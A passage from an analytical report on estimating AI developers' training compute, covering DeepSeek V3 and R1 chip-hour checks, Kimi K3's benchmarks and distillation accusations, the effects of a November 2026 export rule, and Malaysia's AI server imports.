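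The reported chip time provides a check. Of the 2.788 million H800-hours DeepSeek disclosed, 2.664 million went to pre-training, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips. At the H800's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time, so they averaged about 17% of their peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gets 23% because it assumes a slower version of the H800. Both figures are plausible, since they fall within the 15% to 35% that Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes for two other Chinese developers.

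This check would reveal a large understatement but not a small one. If DeepSeek had used five times as many chip-hours as it reported, its utilization would have been only 3% to 5%, which is hard to believe of such efficient engineers. If it had used one and a half times as many, utilization would have been 12% to 15%, which is low but possible. The check also can't distinguish H800s from banned H100s, because both have the same peak speed. Anyone can count the parameters in the released model, but the number of training tokens is DeepSeek's own claim.

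Turning V3 into R1 took little additional computing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and spent another 5,000 H800-hours preparing data. The total is about 147,000 H800-hours, or 5% of what it took to train V3.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips is too small to stand out in monthly trade data. At $25,000 per H100e, it would cost about $51 million. China and Hong Kong's 24% share of world imports under the Federal Reserve's three customs codes implies that they imported about $5 billion of these goods a month in 2023, so the cluster would have been about 1% of a single month's imports. It wouldn't have stood out in a count of chips either. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, Nvidia made more than a million chips designed for China in nine months, which is about 2,000 every half day, roughly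 the number in DeepSeek's cluster.

DeepSeek had access to far more hardware than V3's training run needed. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. CSIS breaks this estimate down into about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, which together equal roughly 24,500 H100e. A 90-day run on all of these chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would have used about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 23 times V3's training compute and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. An analyst who knew the exact inventory and assumed it all went into one run would have greatly overestimated V3's compute, because High-Flyer also needed chips for trading, and DeepSeek needed them for experiments and for answering users.

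The same distinction explains why such different prices for DeepSeek's models are in circulation:

| Item | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1, starting from V3 | $294,000 | About 147,000 H800-hours at $2 |
| V3's final training | $5.6 million | 2.788 million H800-hours at $2 |
| Buying V3's cluster | About $51 million | 2,048 chips with their servers, at $25,000 each |
| All of DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's servers | $1.63 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate, excluding buildings and running costs |

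The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that the first figure leaves out the cost of V3, without which R1 would not exist. DeepSeek says the second leaves out its earlier research and experiments. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a new competitor would have to spend.

Training compute was a poor guide to V3's capability because DeepSeek had better methods than some of its rivals. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but performed significantly worse, since it lacked many of V3's design improvements. Even so, V3's efficiency was roughly in line with the trend. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used close to that amount, and V3 was probably somewhat better than GPT-4.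 CSIS makes the same argument and finds the improvement itself less surprising than the fact that it came from a Chinese company.

### Kimi K3

Days before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports. American officials and AI companies took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*.

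K3 then ranked first for front-end coding on Arena, a site that compares models' answers head to head. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. K3 also ranked ninth for general text, up from 38th, and came third on an index that combines nine tests. Axios declared that America had lost its commanding lead.

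Government testers were less impressed. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US center CAISI published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the other, they attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results, with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for comparison:

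| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on browser exploits | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Highest level of exploit, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times. These results cover only cybersecurity, so they don't show that K3 was equally far behind in other subjects. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do.

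On a broader measure, K3 was close to what earlier Chinese models suggested. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that its preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, and guesses that K3 was about six months behind. Some of K3's high leaderboard positions also came from using more computing power per answer. Moonshot published K3's scores at maximum effort, a setting at which it usually writes many more tokens than its American rivals do in similar tests. According to The Decoder, K3 cost $0.94 per task on average, not much less than the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

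It is still unclear how Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, got enough chips. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the accusations, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

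K3's pre-training may not have needed many of these chips. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 16 of its 896 expert networks process each token. If we assume that it uses 60 billion parameters per token and that Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 25% of their 8-bit peak, about 1,100 GB300s could do that in 90 days. They would fit in 16 racks and cost around $50 million, about the same as DeepSeek's H800 cluster. Doubling both assumed figures would require four times as many chips, and reinforcement learning could add a lot more, but even 62 racks would be easy to miss in the import figures of a country with several large data centers.

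Moonshot's use of foreign data centers is now better documented. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from November, cites a person with knowledge of the company's operations who said that it rents the computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. If so, an analyst who counted only the chips Moonshot owned would have badly underestimated how many it could use. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, explained K3's success in a way that fits this account. He credited a talented team with making up for much of the chip shortage and pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

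The evidence on distillation is mixed. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design. The person who spoke to Reuters said that American safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot down, and that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, which suggests that distillation was helping. But Fable probably wasn't the main source of K3's abilities, because it came out only in June. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts raised this objection. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, or it could have relied on older Claude models. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results.

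The Decoder suggests that K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. This explanation is reasonable, but a developer that concentrated on coding and office work could get the same pattern without copying anyone. The UK and US institutes could help settle the question by giving the same tests to a model from ByteDance, which has banned distillation. If that model also did well on general tests and badly on hacking, K3's scores would be much weaker evidence of copying.

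Chip counts were a better guide to how many people Moonshot could serve. NDTV reports that the company paused new subscriptions less than two days after the launch because its computing capacity was nearly full.

### Chinese developers after the November 2026 rule

If the November rule cut Chinese developers off from every chip they rent abroad, the American advantage would rise from fivefold to eightfold. That would add only about two months to the American lead, assuming that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. But the effect would differ greatly between developers, and Moonshot is much more exposed than a developer with its own data centers.

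The first reports were of delays. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is unlikely to have caused the original delay, because it took effect only on November 19. The model's size could also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on November 23.

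Moonshot's problem is more clearly about chips. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but it expects to need 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Reuters' source thought that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had also scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. At $7.19 per hour, the late-November price of a B300, that money would rent about 2,400 of them for a year, which would exceed BIS's threshold more than tenfold. If Moonshot had used them all for one training run at 25% of their 8-bit peak, it could have done about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

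Data centers that had expected Chinese tenants were meanwhile looking for new ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity. He said that cloud companies in the region had spare chips and were trying to rent them to American buyers. Liquid Compute's index put the price of renting a B300 at $7.72 per hour at the end of October, 7% above the late-November figure. The drop is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because prices were already falling in October. They were also still 58% higher than a year earlier, so computing power was hardly abundant.

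New supplies also slowed. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes the halt as temporary.

The nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware forecasts may not be much wider than the gap before the rule. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and both models came out before November. An ordinary error in test scores can shift the measured gap by two and a half months, which is more than a rise from seven months to nine.

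A few weeks of data can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the measures against distillation. A model released in December would mostly have been built with chips rented in the summer. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, so much of the old computing power may still be available. American companies tightened their defenses against distillation during the autumn, so those defenses will affect new models at about the same time as the rule. And the same Chinese companies face both problems, since Moonshot reportedly rents chips abroad and distills foreign models.

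If Moonshot releases K4 late, it will be hard to tell why. At Moonshot's usual pace, K4 would be due in January, before the licence deadline. A delay could mean that the safeguards against distillation were working, or that Moonshot had lost deals like the Indonesian one early because its suppliers didn't want to wait for the deadline. Analysts would need to know when Moonshot lost access to particular chips and when it began getting fewer answers from American models. Only Moonshot and its suppliers have most of that information.

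### Malaysia

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and the models closest behind have mostly been Chinese or American. But an analyst who judged countries by their imports of AI servers would have expected Malaysia to produce highly capable models. Even after allowing for ordinary computers, its imports from Taiwan in March 2025 amounted to at least 59,000 H100e, enough for 28 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3, or for almost three simultaneous 90-day training runs the size of GPT-5's.

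The chips in Malaysia were real, but most evidence suggests that foreign companies use them. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing because they need it to compete with American developers in training AI models. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes the region's boom to investment from both American and Chinese technology companies. Neither article is detailed enough to show how Malaysia's chips are divided between Chinese and American companies.

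Loan documents can identify data-centre users whom customs records can't, because banks want to know who will pay the rent. According to VietNamNet's *Hàng loạt dự án trung tâm dữ liệu Đông Nam Á*, which cites Bloomberg and the Financial Times, the November rule held up a $6.6 billion loan to expand Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian site serves ByteDance. A bank also withdrew from a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, which serves Alibaba in Malaysia. Loan documents are less useful for counting chips, because a loan may also pay for land, buildings and power equipment.

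Malaysia has advanced chips but rents many of them to others. To train a leading model of its own, it would also need a developer with experienced engineers, suitable data and a reason to spend so much on training. Qian criticizes arguments about China for a similar mistake, treating resources as if they were useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks.

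If Nvidia's halt causes Malaysian server imports to collapse, the main effect on frontier models should therefore appear in China some months later, and an analyst who tracked only Malaysian models would see no effect.

### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with few known chips releases a leading model | The estimate omits rented chips or better methods | Rebuild the training compute from parameters and tokens, then look for rental contracts abroad |
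| The reported chip-hours imply utilization below 5% or above 60% | The analyst has used the wrong chip, number format or parameter count | Recalculate with the parameters used per token and the peak speed for the right format |
| A model's reported cost is a tiny fraction of its developer's spending on servers | The cost covers only the final run | Add experiments, earlier models and the cost of owning the chips |
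| A country imports many AI servers but releases no leading models | The analyst has mistaken location for use | Identify the tenants from loans, contracts and company accounts |
| A model leads one ranking but does badly on another | The first test is too narrow, or the model used much more computing per answer | Compare results on a broad index and on private tests, at similar cost per task |
| A release slips soon after a new export rule | The delay began before the rule | Compare the original schedule with the dates when the developer lost access to chips |
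| Countries' totals add up to more than chipmakers sold | The analyst has counted some chips under both their location and their user | Assign each chip once, then compare the sum with world sales |
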